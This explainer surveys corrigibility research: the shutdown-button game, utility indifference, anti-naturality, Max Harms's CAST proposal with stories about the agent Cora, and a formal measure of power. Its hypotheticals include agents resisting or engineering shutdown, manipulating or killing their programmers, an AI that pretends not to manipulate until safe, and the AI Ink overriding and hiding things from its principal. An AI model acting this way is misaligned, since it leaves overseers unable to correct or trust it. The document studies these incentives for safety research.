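# Corrigibility Defined as Empowering the Principal

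## The shutdown problem and the search for a formal definition

An AI system is corrigible if it helps the people responsible for it to switch it off, change its goals or repair its faults, or at least stays out of their way. But nearly any goal gives a capable system a reason to resist. The system will achieve less of its goal if somebody switches it off or gives it a different one, and a clever enough system can work this out.

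The term "corrigible" goes back to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and suggested "corrigible reasoning" in May 2014. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, took it up that year and tried, without success, to define mathematically what a corrigible agent would want. A series of essays that opens with Max Harms's *0. CAST* (2024) made another attempt, based on the idea that a corrigible agent is one that gives particular people the power to fix it.

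All of this work uses a few terms from decision theory. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts in pursuit of goals. The principal is the person or group that an agent serves and that should be able to correct it. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action for every situation it may meet. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected value of an action is the average of those numbers across its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The textbook agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

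### The three-step game

MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced the first technical treatment of corrigibility on 18 October 2014, three months before the workshop it was written for. That paper, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), sets at least four requirements for a corrigible agent. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

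That is a lot to formalise at once, so they study the shutdown game, a simplified version that isolates shutdown, the bluntest form of correction. The AI first acts. The programmers then either press a stop button or leave it alone, and the AI observes which. Finally, the AI acts again. The researchers did not expect to put such a button on a real machine.

The programmers have a utility function $U_N$ for normal operation, which is their first and possibly flawed attempt at stating what they want, and a second one, $U_S$, which rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two into a single function $U$ that meets five desiderata, meaning behaviours that a corrigible agent ought to show:

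1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to bring the press about in some other way.
4. It builds subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises $U_N$.

The list has lasted. Nayebi (2026) still takes it, in paraphrase, as the definition of corrigibility.

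The first item is easy to meet, and Harms has an example that shows how little it buys. Take an agent with this scoring rule:

- if nobody presses the button, one point for every paperclip in the solar system;
- if the button gets destroyed, −100 points, whatever the number of paperclips;
- if someone presses the button and the agent keeps running, −100 points;
- if someone presses the button and the agent shuts down, 100 points.

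Once someone has pressed the button, this agent scores 200 points more by shutting down than by carrying on, so it shuts down. But suppose paperclips are easy to make, and the agent expects to make a trillion of them if nobody interferes. A one per cent chance of a press then lowers its expected score by about ten billion points. So in step one it encases the button in concrete, which avoids the penalty for destroying it, or kills everybody who could press it.

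In Harms's variant, paperclips are hard to make, and the first line of the rule becomes 100 times the fraction of the solar system's volume that consists of paperclips. Any output the agent can manage scores close to 0, while a button press followed by a shutdown scores 100, so the agent presses its own button.

Soares and colleagues prove the general version. Suppose that some manipulative action costs the agent $\chi$ in normal operation and raises by $\delta$ the probability that the button stays unpressed. The agent prefers to manipulate whenever

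$$\delta\,(v - c) > p\,\chi$$

where $v$ is the value of normal operation after the manipulation, $c$ is the payoff for shutting down, and $p$ is the probability that the button would have stayed unpressed anyway. However expensive the manipulation, a low enough $c$ makes it worthwhile. A mirror-image theorem covers payoffs that are too high, and it has an ugly corollary: an agent that wants the press and cannot reach the button may do deliberate harm so that the programmers press it.

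Much the same problems arise if a spoken command replaces the physical button. The first agent has a reason to silence every human at once, and the second has a reason to frighten people into giving the order. If the rule refers instead to what an uninvolved human observer would have commanded, killing no longer helps, but the agent still gains by manipulating the observer's judgement. Harms traces the problem to the agent both obeying the command and trying to control whether it is given.

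The problem does not depend on a careless choice of scores either. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about agents that meet a few conditions, none of which looks dangerous. The theorems suggest that such an agent will often interfere with the button, either to stop a press or to bring one about, and will accept a cost to do it. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will usually prefer one state of the button to the other, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up early on to influence the button later. This creates a difficult trade-off, because we also want useful agents to be patient.

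Soares and colleagues considered adding a penalty for each bad behavior and rejected the idea, comparing it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. An agent that has a reason to deceive its programmers, but is penalized for deception, has a reason to look for ways of misleading them that the penalty's definition of "deception" doesn't cover. Even if it finds none, the programmers have built a system that searches for ways to harm them.

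### Utility indifference

Both failures, resisting shutdown and causing it, occur because the agent expects a higher payoff with the button in one state than in the other. In a simple enough game, the programmers can remove both incentives by setting the shutdown payoff equal to the most that normal operation could yield. In more realistic settings this balance does not last, because the agent's expectations change. Winning a lottery would make it expect more from staying on, and a setback would make it expect more from shutting down.

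Utility indifference, a technique due to Stuart Armstrong, one of the co-authors of the 2015 paper, keeps the two sides level by adding a correction that moves with the agent's prospects. Write $a_1$ for the action in step one. The combined function is

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses} \\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if someone presses} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1]$$

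The first term of $f$ adds the utility the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button. The second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The expected value is then the same with or without the press, so the agent will not give up any utility to change the odds of a press. Since $f$ does not depend on the action in step three, an agent that observes a press still does best by shutting down, so up to this point it behaves as the programmers wanted.

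But an agent that will give up no utility to influence the button will also give up none to keep it working. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines halt safely on a shutdown command is even slightly inconvenient, the agent won't do it. Machines that cannot stop would score terribly under $U_S$, but $f$ rises to offset the loss exactly, so the agent completely fails the fourth desideratum.

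The agent may also arrange for the button to be pressed, because before step two it behaves exactly like an agent that is certain nobody will press it. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button goes unpressed only on heads, so the correction gives the agent 10 on tails as well. It then expects 10, so it builds the arm. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news, and the same logic can lead an agent to take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

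They thought a better treatment of counterfactuals might fix the second failure. They were more pessimistic about the first, because compensation for lost shutdown ability seemed central to how the balancing works. These results apply to one way of combining $U_N$ and $U_S$ and do not prove that no utility function could solve the problem.

Harms has a broader objection, which would apply even if the mathematics worked perfectly. The indifferent agent would have no reason to repair a stop button that had broken by accident, since the repair takes effort and gains the agent nothing. It would also have no reason to volunteer information that its principal needs to decide well, or to ask before doing something strange. The indifference covers only the button. If the paperclip agent had a weapon that reliably killed all humans, it would very likely use it, because people can obstruct paperclip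 production in many ways that don't involve a button. Harms grants that MIRI never promised that indifference would solve these problems. Still, the third of the four requirements in the 2015 paper is a tendency to repair broken safety measures, and indifference does not provide one.

The paper ends with the question of how much time and effort an agent should put into preserving its own off-switch. Putting in none leads to the building site problem, while doing whatever it takes means using up valuable resources to check and recheck that the agent could shut down if asked. Harms thinks the question has no good answer if shutdown is treated on its own, because the parts of corrigibility depend on one another. He compares working on them one at a time to building an animal organ by organ, where the fact that each half-finished animal is dead is no evidence about a complete one. He also objects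 that $U_N$ and $U_S$, as the paper presents them, both score the state of the world rather than the relationship between the agent and the people it answers to.

### Anti-naturality

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another co-author of the 2015 paper, has since argued that the problem is more fundamental than a missing formula. Survival, resources and the preservation of one's current goals help with almost any goal, so agents with very different aims tend to pursue them. A corrigible agent, however, would let its principal shut it down, take away its resources or change its goals. Yudkowsky calls such a property anti-natural because it conflicts with the pursuit of most goals, so goal-directed agents tend to lose or resist it. He compares this to taking a system that has learned arithmetic from many problems and training it to hold, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. The system might learn the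 exception on familiar problems but would still apply ordinary arithmetic to unfamiliar ones.

Harms argues that as an agent becomes competent, it learns to protect its mind and body from interference. This habit is useful, and even a corrigible agent should take shelter if an electromagnetic pulse is about to fry its circuits. The worry is that the agent may generalise the habit and also resist interference from its programmers.

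Corrigibility can be anti-natural without being impossible or contrived. Harms and Yudkowsky probably agree that a mature superintelligence could build a corrigible agent, and Harms thinks the concept is simple enough for most alien civilisations to have hit upon it. They disagree about how strong the pressure against corrigibility is. Harms holds that an opposing force may exist, since an agent that is nearly corrigible might let its makers finish making it so, but he does not claim to know which force is stronger. When he wrote the sequence, he knew of no published experiment that demonstrated anti-naturality, although he expected the pressure to be visible even in fairly weak systems.

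A precise definition would help experimenters find out whether training makes an agent less corrigible, since they need to measure its corrigibility before and after. A formula also lets anyone take a toy problem, work out what the highest-scoring agent does, and see whether it does anything horrible. This is hard with a description in words, because readers can easily imagine a considerate human servant and let that servant's good sense fill the gaps. Yudkowsky has a related concern that if the central principle is not simple enough to formalise and check, good behaviour in a weak system gives little assurance about a stronger one that thinks the same principle through again.

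Harms wanted a formula more for testing than for training. He considered a simple concept that one can convey by example more important than a formula, and warned that an explicit metric tends to keep people from noticing similar but better concepts.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

Harms is a researcher at MIRI, but he presents this agenda as his own independent work, not the institute's position. He calls an agent corrigible when it robustly acts to empower its principal to freely fix flaws in the agent and its actions. "Freely" excludes an agent that secretly steers the person doing the fixing. "Robustly" means that the behaviour should survive damage to the agent and mistakes in its design.

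CAST stands for Corrigibility As Singular Target. The contentious part is "singular", which means that corrigibility is the AI's only ultimate goal. The AI makes coffee or paperclips because the principal asked, not because it values either. It isn't given honesty, harmlessness or human welfare as a second ultimate goal, because Harms expects any such addition to bring back reasons to resist correction. Unlike the paperclip agent above, a CAST agent would have no separate goal to compete with a shutdown rule.

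He published the numbered parts in June 2024. Part 1 (7 June) argues for the strategy. Part 2 (8 June) describes about thirty desired behaviours, mostly through short stories. Part 3 (9 June) has two halves, the first on definitions and the shutdown game and the second on the formula. Part 4 reviews earlier writing on corrigibility, and Part 5 lists open questions (both 10 June). In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) restated the plan for foundation models, the large general-purpose networks that developers adapt to many uses.

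In an interview on 19 October 2025, Harms told Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, that essentially no empirical work had followed the proposal: no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing the idea. The following month he withdrew the formula, which he said in an edit to *0. CAST* had "failed catastrophically", but he continued to defend corrigibility as the goal to aim for.

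## The behaviours a corrigible agent should show

Harms wrote two plain-English definitions of corrigibility. He used the looser one in Part 2 of the sequence, alongside stories about how a corrigible agent behaves. Under this definition, the agent robustly does the opposite of the genie in "be careful what you wish for" tales, who grants a wish exactly as worded and makes the wisher suffer for it. The agent cautiously regards itself as a tool that may have flaws, and it focuses on empowering the principal to fix those flaws and its mistakes.

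A day later, in Part 3, Harms sharpened this into a definition about the principal freely fixing flaws in the agent's structure, thoughts and actions, including the consequences of those actions. The definition also requires the agent to take particular care not to create problems that the principal didn't foresee, which the genie stories had only implied. It adds the word "freely" and drops the image of the flawed tool. Harms associated that image with MIRI, and thought it overemphasised what the agent believes about itself and how its designers build it, and underemphasised what the agent ultimately wants.

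Harms expected the word "robustly" to recover most of what was good in the image of the agent as a flawed tool. His example is a factory that makes spacecraft parts. If somebody sabotages a robust factory, it either keeps making good parts, perhaps more slowly, or halts and alerts the people who depend on it, rather than shipping defective parts. Harms traces several behaviours to robustness, including conservatism, a narrow scope of action and a preference for straightforward methods. A robust agent should even stay safe if a cosmic ray flips the sign of its utility function.

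"Flaw" is also a technical term, meaning a feature of the world that somebody judges, by their own values, to be worse than it could have been. Fixing a flaw means improving that feature by the same standard. If Bob cleans a mess off his carpet, he has fixed a flaw, even if a world war starts meanwhile. This definition is so broad that nearly any order from the principal can count as an attempt to fix a flaw. Potham and Harms later made the breadth explicit, describing the goal as empowering people to "guide, correct, and control" the AI.

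### Cora and Prince

The stories concern Cora, a purely corrigible agent, and Prince, her principal. Cora does household chores and has some of the powers of a genie. Harms asks readers to picture Cora as an egoless tool, not a person, and to think of Prince at times as a group of operators. He considers housework an extremely reckless use for an AI this capable, and he doesn't present Prince as an example to follow. The stories are meant only to show what Cora would do in contrived situations, and why.

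The main list has 29 behaviours, and four more stories deal with principals who disagree. They fall into six rough groups, though Harms doesn't sort them this way.

| Family | What Cora does |
|---|---|
| Deference and shutdown | Obeys orders; shuts down without protest; asks whether to tidy up first; asks what vague orders mean; takes decisions back to Prince; plays for time when she can't reach him; carries out an informed order that will cost him his life |
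| Transparency, honesty and legibility | Learns Prince's language; keeps a journal he can search; answers honestly; keeps her thinking within his understanding; looks for her own flaws unprompted; spares him irrelevant thoughts; lets him set how much she reports |
| Low impact, reversibility and local scope | Puts things back; prefers reversible actions; saves resources; keeps tasks to the scale he meant; leaves the wider world's problems to him; prefers familiar methods to clever ones; hands him her money-making ideas and doesn't enrich herself |
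| Non-manipulation | Doesn't change his values without consent; asks how to handle information that might harm him |
| Protecting the principal | Removes hazards; keeps herself in working order; shields him from attackers |
| Successors, death and conflict | Tests copies of herself for corrigibility; goes dormant if he dies; accepts a second principal if he insists; when the two disagree, takes the less drastic option; stops one from injuring the other; won't drop one on the other's word; shuts down if either orders it |

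Obedience is harder to derive than it looks. Suppose Prince tells Cora to draw pictures of cats. She wants him to have the power to correct her, but cat pictures seem unrelated to that, so a foolish agent might conclude that drawing them doesn't matter. Cora reasons that his spoken commands are part of his power to correct her, and that ignoring even one would reduce it. She therefore treats the order as correcting her mistake of not drawing cats. When a reader asked Harms why an agent whose only goal is corrigibility would fetch an apple in the video game *Minecraft*, he gave essentially the same answer.

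Obeying a shutdown order takes a further step of reasoning, because an agent that is shut down can't help its principal correct anything. Cora notices this when Prince orders her into an indefinite coma, but she doesn't act on it. If she has a flaw, shutting down quickly is one of the best ways to help him deal with it, and the flaw might be what makes her reluctant. So she gives little weight to her own view and shuts down. When he gives the same order on another occasion, while she is painting his car, she asks whether to put the paint away first.

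In the story about legibility, Cora's ideas on biology and medicine have grown too complicated for Prince to follow. He can't fix mistakes he can't follow, so she warns him. She suggests teaching him some biology, writing a book about her current views, and deliberately forgetting her more eccentric beliefs. She waits for his agreement before changing how she thinks, because acting without it might magnify a flaw in a way he would struggle to notice. By the same reasoning, she limits how much she tells him. When she has an unremarkable thought about a bird outside the window, she writes it in her journal and leaves him alone, since he needs his attention for other things.

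A corrigible agent should prefer reversible actions. Suppose Cora, the agent, finds a candle burning safely in an empty room. If she blows it out and Prince, her principal, wanted it lit, he can light it again, but if she leaves it and it was burning by mistake, the wax is gone. So she blows it out and tells him, in case he had an urgent reason to keep it lit. The argument against building a factory to mass-produce cat drawings is similar. If Prince turns out to want the factory, he can order one later, but a factory is hard to undo once it's built.

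Manipulation is much less straightforward. Prince gets drunk on Friday nights, which makes him temporarily worse at correcting Cora and may shorten his life. Cora has discovered a drug that would remove his desire for alcohol. She could ignore the habit, suggest that he stop and offer him the drug, or slip it to him. She expects that only slipping it to him would work, and that he would approve afterwards. Doing so would directly empower him, but she rejects it because such actions often have nasty indirect effects and might shift power from him to her. Instead, she suggests that he stop and offers him the drug. He declines and tells her to be even more wary of changing his values without his consent.

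Cora protects Prince because a dead or imprisoned principal can't correct anybody. When armed men come to the door and ask where he is, she considers poisoning them or altering what they believe or care about, but both seem too drastic. She also considers lying, but she may have misread the situation, and a lie could make Prince trust her less in future. She instead misleads them without saying anything false, then goes straight to Prince to report what she did, because she is especially likely to make mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

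The reasoning is most strained in the last family of behaviours. Prince has made his friend Harry a second principal. While Prince is asleep, Harry tells Cora to stop counting Prince as a principal. She refuses, because after such a change she would no longer want Prince to be able to reverse it. In another story, Harry orders her into a coma so that he can alter her mind himself. She shouts to wake Prince, asks Harry whether he is sure, and then shuts down. Prince may end up as powerless as if she had obeyed the first order, but she treats obeying a shutdown order as too important to depend on the consequences. Harms acknowledges that corrigibility doesn't solve conflicts between principals in general. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of autonomous systems built on language models, similarly treats whose interests come first as partly a question of governance.

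Harms later added a behaviour he had left out. Cora's understanding of personal identity grows so subtle that "what Prince wants" becomes ambiguous, since "Prince" could mean the body, the memories, the legal person or several other things. She is tempted to reinterpret her goal in the way she now finds most natural. Instead, she treats the temptation as a warning sign, tells Prince, and keeps to her old understanding as best she can. When Prince can't follow the philosophy, she offers to write it all down and shut herself off.

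### The costs, and a kinder agent

Harms also wrote six stories in which Cora does what a corrigible agent would do and the result is bad.

- Intrusiveness: she trails around after Prince while he is trying to relax, because she wants him to notice her flaws. She stops only when he explains that he needs time away from her to correct her well.
- Indifference: she finds a cheap treatment for stomach ulcers and doesn't mention it, because she was looking for ways to make money and saw no profit in it.
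- Rigidity: she overhears that Prince is gluten-intolerant and buys ordinary bread anyway, since that was the order and the shop takes returns.
- Immorality: Prince tells her to kill a burglar. She warns him that he could never undo it and proposes disabling the man instead. He says he understands and that time is short, so she kills the burglar.
- Irresponsibility: she discovers a euphoric drug that slowly causes infertility. She expects that Prince will sell it and later deny knowing about the side effect, but she tells him about it anyway, with warnings.
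- Myopia: Prince leaves more and more physical work to her and grows unfit and unhappy. She considers each chore separately and says nothing until the harm shows.

In a later comment he added a seventh behaviour, which mainly makes the agent less useful. In the example, Prince has set up an automated test of Cora's hacking skills, and the target machine isn't responding. She thinks there's an 80 per cent chance he wants her to find an unconventional way in, and she doubts that trying would do any harm. But she can't ask him, so she submits a report on her uncertainty instead and fails to demonstrate her skills.

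Some of these behaviours are easy to live with, because Prince can adjust them with an instruction once he notices them. After the ulcer episode, for example, he tells Cora to bring him anything of large humanitarian interest. The burglar and the infertility drug are different, because Prince's instructions won't help if Prince is the problem. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including malicious ones. Cora doesn't fit neatly into either category. She won't take orders from the armed men at the door, but if Prince wanted to use her to kill someone, the only check would be a warning. According to the survey, nobody yet knows how to design an agent that defers to legitimate authority and still keeps ethical limits against misuse. Harms doesn't claim to know either. He told Wiblin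 in 2025 that agents built this way would be "amoral" and that the plan is extremely dangerous, and in *0. CAST* he says that a superintelligent one must answer only to wise representatives.

For contrast, he describes Ink, who resembles Cora in some ways but isn't corrigible. Most readers would probably prefer Ink as a neighbour. When Prince orders a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, she refuses and offers him accurate history instead. She also refuses to kick a puppy. When told to throw away all the food in the pantry, she gives the good tins to a food bank. When asked to schedule a clinic's patients to cut waiting times, she notices that elderly patients need longer and changes the plan for their sake, even though the clinic then sees fewer people.

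In another story, Ink accidentally discovers a chemical weapon, keeps it secret from Prince, and tries to forget the details herself. In the matching case of the infertility drug, Cora tells him. Ink's secrecy may well lead to a better outcome, but Prince can't correct a decision he doesn't know about, and if Ink's judgement were bad, he would have no way of finding out. Harms wants corrigibility for cases where the AI's values are wrong and nobody has noticed, and an AI with bad values could be just as confident as Ink.

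Ink can also be incorrigible by being too deferential. When Prince tells her to stay in a room and keep drawing cats while he leaves, she follows him out to keep him involved. Keeping a human in the loop is also on Cora's list, but Ink disobeys a direct order to do it.

### What corrigibility is not

Harms thinks people most often confuse corrigibility with satisfying the principal's true preferences. He separates the two with a gamble. Suppose that the principal values some action at 100, for instance having the AI create a superior copy of itself. There is a 40 per cent chance that the attempt goes irreversibly wrong, which is worth −100 to the principal. The chance will pass before anybody can ask. The expected value of trying is

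$$0.6 \times 100 + 0.4 \times (-100) = 20$$

If doing nothing is worth 0, an agent that shares the principal's preferences makes the attempt. Cora tries only if Prince has already ordered the attempt and confirmed that he understands the risk. Harms suspects that a well-designed corrigible agent wouldn't do the calculation at all, and would reject the action as outside what it has permission to do.

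The candle argument doesn't quite cover this case, because the offer expires and declining it is as irreversible as accepting it. The reason for inaction must be something else, either a particular aversion to terrible outcomes or a rule that the agent does nothing drastic without permission. Harms appeals to both, under the heading of robustness.

Another reason he separates the two goals is that they lead to different results when training only partly succeeds. An agent that is nearly aligned with the principal's preferences will probably defend the parts where it differs, since it considers those parts right. An agent that is nearly corrigible, he thinks, is at least somewhat likely to keep the simplest parts of corrigibility, such as letting people switch it off. He also doubts that people, especially in groups, have coherent preferences to satisfy. An AI that must first work out what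 they would want if they were coherent has to choose among many possible answers, which gives it many opportunities to manipulate them.

Seth Herd, who works on AI that follows instructions, questioned whether the difference is real. He suggested that a corrigible agent wants what its principal wants at each moment. If the principal doesn't want anybody to manipulate his future values, the agent doesn't want to either, and it needs no separate rule against it. Harms replied with an example. On Monday he wants to be someone who, on Tuesday, wants to want to exercise, but he doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons. An agent that serves his wants might rearrange them anyway. A corrigible agent, he said, ignores the wish and follows his instructions, even if his distrust is unjustified.

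Herd thought they were saying the same thing. On his view, Max on Monday both wants and doesn't want the change, so a good agent would ask him to clarify. Harms answered that Max's confusion doesn't mean the AI will be confused. He imagined an AI that reads a person's innermost desires with nanomachines and arranges the world to match. If it is confident that it knows better than the person, it won't stop when told to, because stopping is a poor way to satisfy those desires. This is the problem of fully updated deference, in which an agent that defers only because it is uncertain stops deferring once it has learned enough. Herd's proposal works only while the AI still has something to ask, so Harms's argument seems stronger, at least for very capable systems.

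Fully aligned and corrigible agents also behave differently in ordinary cases. Suppose Alice has written on her blog that ice cream cheers her up. She is sad, and she sends her agent out for groceries. A sale leaves the agent with spare money, and it thinks she would want ice cream. In a comment thread, Harms and one of his readers agreed that a fully aligned agent would buy it and a corrigible agent wouldn't.

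Harms also objects to calling Cora servile. A servile genie carries out orders and volunteers nothing, whereas Cora looks for her own flaws and reports them. A servile genie could also manipulate its principal. Suppose the principal orders a shutdown and the genie would rather stay on. It may ask whether it has understood the order, and some reasonable ways of phrasing that question would lead the principal to change his mind. A rule to follow orders doesn't stop the genie from choosing one of those phrasings. Harms says he might prefer a cautious form of servility if it were easier to train, but he suspects that a developer who aimed for it would instead get a genie that does what you say and not what you mean.

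When Harms taught ChatGPT about corrigibility, it tended to describe corrigible agents as generally cautious. That is roughly true of Cora, but a purely cautious superintelligence might decide that humans are dangerous and keep them away from the controls. Cora lets Prince decide even when that is risky. If he orders something dangerous, she may check three times that he understands, and then she does it. In Harms's view, her job is to make sure that any irrecoverable disaster she has a part in follows from her principal's informed choice, not to prevent disaster. She needn't be cautious at all where a failure would be easy to fix.

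Harms also rejects general empowerment, although he describes corrigibility in terms of power. An AI that maximised its principal's power might expect to deliver less of it if the principal switched it off. It could therefore turn him into a superintelligence, whether or not he wanted that, and make him dictator of the galaxy before handing him the off-switch. This gets worse the less power-hungry the principal is, because he would object to more of the plan. Harms also values things that make him weak, such as lazy Sunday afternoons, and fears that such an AI would take them away. The definition guards against this by limiting the power to fixing flaws and requiring that the principal be free. But "flaw" is a very broad term, so the restriction may be weaker than it sounds.

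### One idea or a collection

For most of his career, Harms thought of corrigibility as a "grab-bag" of appealing properties. He writes in *0. CAST* that he changed his mind in 2023, and now sees one simple idea behind obedience, conservatism, transparency, low impact and willingness to accept shutdown. On this view, corrigibility is that underlying idea, which the list of properties and the definition both try to describe. He allows that "allow changes" might describe it better.

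If the behaviours share one source, a developer can train an AI for that source and hope that the AI will extend it sensibly to new situations. If they are separate, an AI with corrigibility as its only goal actually has about thirty goals, and somebody has to decide how to trade them off against each other.

Harms asks readers whether they could predict what Cora would do in a new situation, and whether other people who claim to understand corrigibility would agree with them. He also asks whether the source of her behaviour feels like a single concept that an alien civilisation might also have, or like a gerrymandered list. He offers these questions for reflection and reports no results.

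The limited evidence on agreement comes from Harms's readers. *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* is an outside writer's attempt to restate the sequence for a wider audience, and Harms commented that the writer had grasped the essence. Herd, however, reread the stories during his exchange with Harms and still found that everything in them looked like a version of "do what I want". He might still predict Cora's actions correctly, just as people can agree on whether a sentence is grammatical without agreeing on the rule. But the interesting cases are those where the two readings imply different actions, and he and Harms did disagree about those.

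The sharper definition explains some of Cora's behaviours in the stories better than others. Honesty, the journal, learning English and the care over copies follow fairly directly from wanting Prince to be able to correct her. But when Cora returns a dictionary to its shelf, Harms concedes that it isn't obvious whether this empowers Prince. She does it because she is "naturally conservative". Secretly drugging Prince would initially empower him, but general wariness stops her. If Prince orders her to sacrifice him to save five other people, she makes sure that he understands and then obeys, although nobody will be left to correct her. She follows a rule that puts responding to him now ahead of his power later.

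Harms can reasonably explain the wariness by "robustly" and the objection to drugging by "freely", but then much of the list comes from these two adverbs rather than from empowerment alone. Whether the combination still counts as one concept is partly a matter of taste. Harms compares it to "lake", a clear enough idea even though people can argue about what counts as inland or standing water. He isn't sure what Cora should do if an intruder holds Prince at gunpoint and Prince tells her to shut down so that the intruder can take her over.

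In the comments below the stories, Rubi Hudson, another alignment researcher, argued against treating corrigibility as a single concept. Hudson thought the stories showed well why each behaviour helps, but not that the behaviours belong together. If any second goal is dangerous, as Harms holds, it is important to know exactly where corrigibility ends, so that no extra goals are included by mistake. Hudson would start with the minimal requirement, that the AI shuts down when somebody presses the button, and add others only to fill the remaining gaps.

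Hudson also finds it more natural to think of corrigibility as a modifier that can apply to almost any goal. Utility indifference is one example. Another is a constraint, as in an agent that makes as many paperclips as possible provided that it always shuts down when told. Hudson suspected that Harms's plan might be of this type, with obedience as the main goal and corrigibility as the modifier.

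Harms asked how such an agent would divide its efforts. Two corrigible agents, one built on a desire for paperclips and the other on a desire for diamonds, would behave identically if both put everything they had into being corrigible, so their original goals would make no difference. If each was corrigible only up to some point and then returned to its original goal, somebody would have to decide where that point was, and Harms didn't think there was a natural one. He argued that any spare time, money, energy or computing power could go into making the agent a little more transparent, cautious or robust, and he challenged Hudson to name a situation where it couldn't. In his view, an agent that makes diamonds when it could be studying its own flaws is only semi-corrigible.

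Hudson accepted the description but objected to calling all of it corrigibility. In Hudson's view, an agent is corrigible if it shuts down when asked and doesn't manipulate anyone, and "writes useful self critiques" is a separate property that one might also want. Harms then restated his claim in Hudson's terms, saying that there is a fairly simple goal that would produce corrigibility, obedience and other good properties as by-products if it were an agent's only goal.

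Part of the dispute is about what "corrigibility" means. Harms's argument from spare resources works only if an agent can always be more corrigible, which is true if corrigibility means empowering a principal but not if it merely means not resisting one. A goal that the agent can never finish also has a drawback, because the agent will put its spare time into being corrected, as when Cora trails after Prince on his evening off.

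The rest of the dispute is about which parts of corrigibility are hard. *Simplifying Corrigibility* (Hudson, 2024) cuts MIRI's five desiderata for the shutdown game to one, that the agent doesn't try to prevent its own shutdown. Hudson argues that only this property is anti-natural, meaning that a ranking of end states can't straightforwardly express it. On this view, designers can write the other properties into the AI's ordinary goal, as a preference for outcomes that are easy to reverse and close to the present state of the world. Hudson treats even the avoidance of building incorrigible successors this way, arguing that building them would be a catastrophe but, like steering an asteroid into the Earth, not a failure of corrigibility.

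This division looks weakest for non-manipulation. One commenter asked how anybody could tell, from the physical state of the universe in a hundred years, whether an AI had manipulated a person in 2032. Hudson replied that researchers don't yet have the tools to make an AI take low-impact, reversible actions, but that such tools, if developed, should also prevent manipulation in the short term. Harms warned that an AI which cares only about remaining easy to shut down would resist the later additions. If it is trained not to manipulate people, it may learn to pretend not to until it is safe to stop pretending. This warning applies to an AI that actively pursues shutdownability, but less clearly to the kind Hudson has in mind, which is merely indifferent to changes in its goals. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) later formalised the modifier idea.

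## Measuring how much power a person has

Harms defines corrigibility in terms of empowering the principal, so to turn the definition into a formula he first needed to quantify how much power a person has. In his sense, a person has power over some part of the world to the extent that their values shape it through their actions, so that acting on what they want tends to get it for them. People can also have power over things they don't care about, because they could have used that power if their values had been different.

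### The causal model

The formula starts from a Bayes net, a diagram in which each node represents a variable and each arrow represents a direct influence. In Harms's example, a woman called Alice has values that depend on things such as her genes and whether somebody has brainwashed her. Her values affect both her deliberate actions and her body language. Her actions also depend on her beliefs, and they influence things such as what she eats and whether Bob likes her.

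Harms reduces all this to four nodes:

- Environment: everything upstream of Alice's values.
- Values: what she wants, written as a function that gives each outcome a utility.
- Actions: what she deliberately does.
- Domain: the part of the world at stake, such as her diet.

The Environment influences the other three nodes. Values influence Actions and the Domain, and Actions influence the Domain. The arrow directly from Values to the Domain covers every way Alice's wishes could affect the outcome without her choosing to express them, such as when somebody reads her body language. Much of the formula's complexity comes from that arrow.

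Harms also assumes that nothing has zero probability. The Environment can push Alice strongly towards particular values, but every other set of values keeps at least a tiny chance. Whatever she values, there is also at least a tiny chance that she takes any possible action, including doing nothing. One can therefore always ask what Alice would have done in exactly the same environment if she had wanted something else. The assumption is an idealisation, since it rules out perfect brainwashing.

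Harms first calculates power for one particular environment and one particular set of values, and calls the result local power. He fixes the environment first so that a correlation between a person's values and what happens isn't mistaken for power. Suppose an AI generates a random number and uses it to decide both which food to make Alice love and which food to cook. Anyone who learned that Alice loves pizza could infer that the AI will cook pizza, so her values would appear to affect what it cooks, although they don't. If the random number is already fixed as part of the environment, imagining different values for Alice doesn't change what the AI cooks.

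### Local power

Here $x$ is the environment, $v$ is Alice's values, and $v(d)$ is how good an outcome $d$ is by her standards. The symbol $\sim$ means a random draw. $P$ is the best available estimate of how the world works, whether ours or the AI's, and $Q$ is a fixed distribution over possible values.

$$\begin{aligned}\text{localPower}(x,v) =\;& E_{v'\sim Q,\; a\sim P(A\mid x,v),\; d\sim P(D\mid x,v',a)}\,[v(d)] \\ -\;& E_{v'\sim Q,\; a'\sim P(A\mid x,v'),\; d'\sim P(D\mid x,v',a')}\,[v(d')]\end{aligned}$$

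The top line takes four steps:

1. Draw an alternative set of values, $v'$, at random from $Q$.
2. Choose an action as Alice would if she held her own values, $v$.
3. Work out what happens if she takes that action but actually holds $v'$.
4. Score the outcome by $v$.

The bottom line is a baseline that differs from the top line only in step 2, where the action comes from $v'$. In both lines, the rest of the world responds to somebody whose values are $v'$, and the outcome is scored using $v$, so the subtraction isolates the benefit of the action coming from $v$ rather than $v'$. Harms subtracted a baseline so that zero would match the ordinary meaning of "powerless", but the subtraction turned out to have disastrous effects elsewhere.

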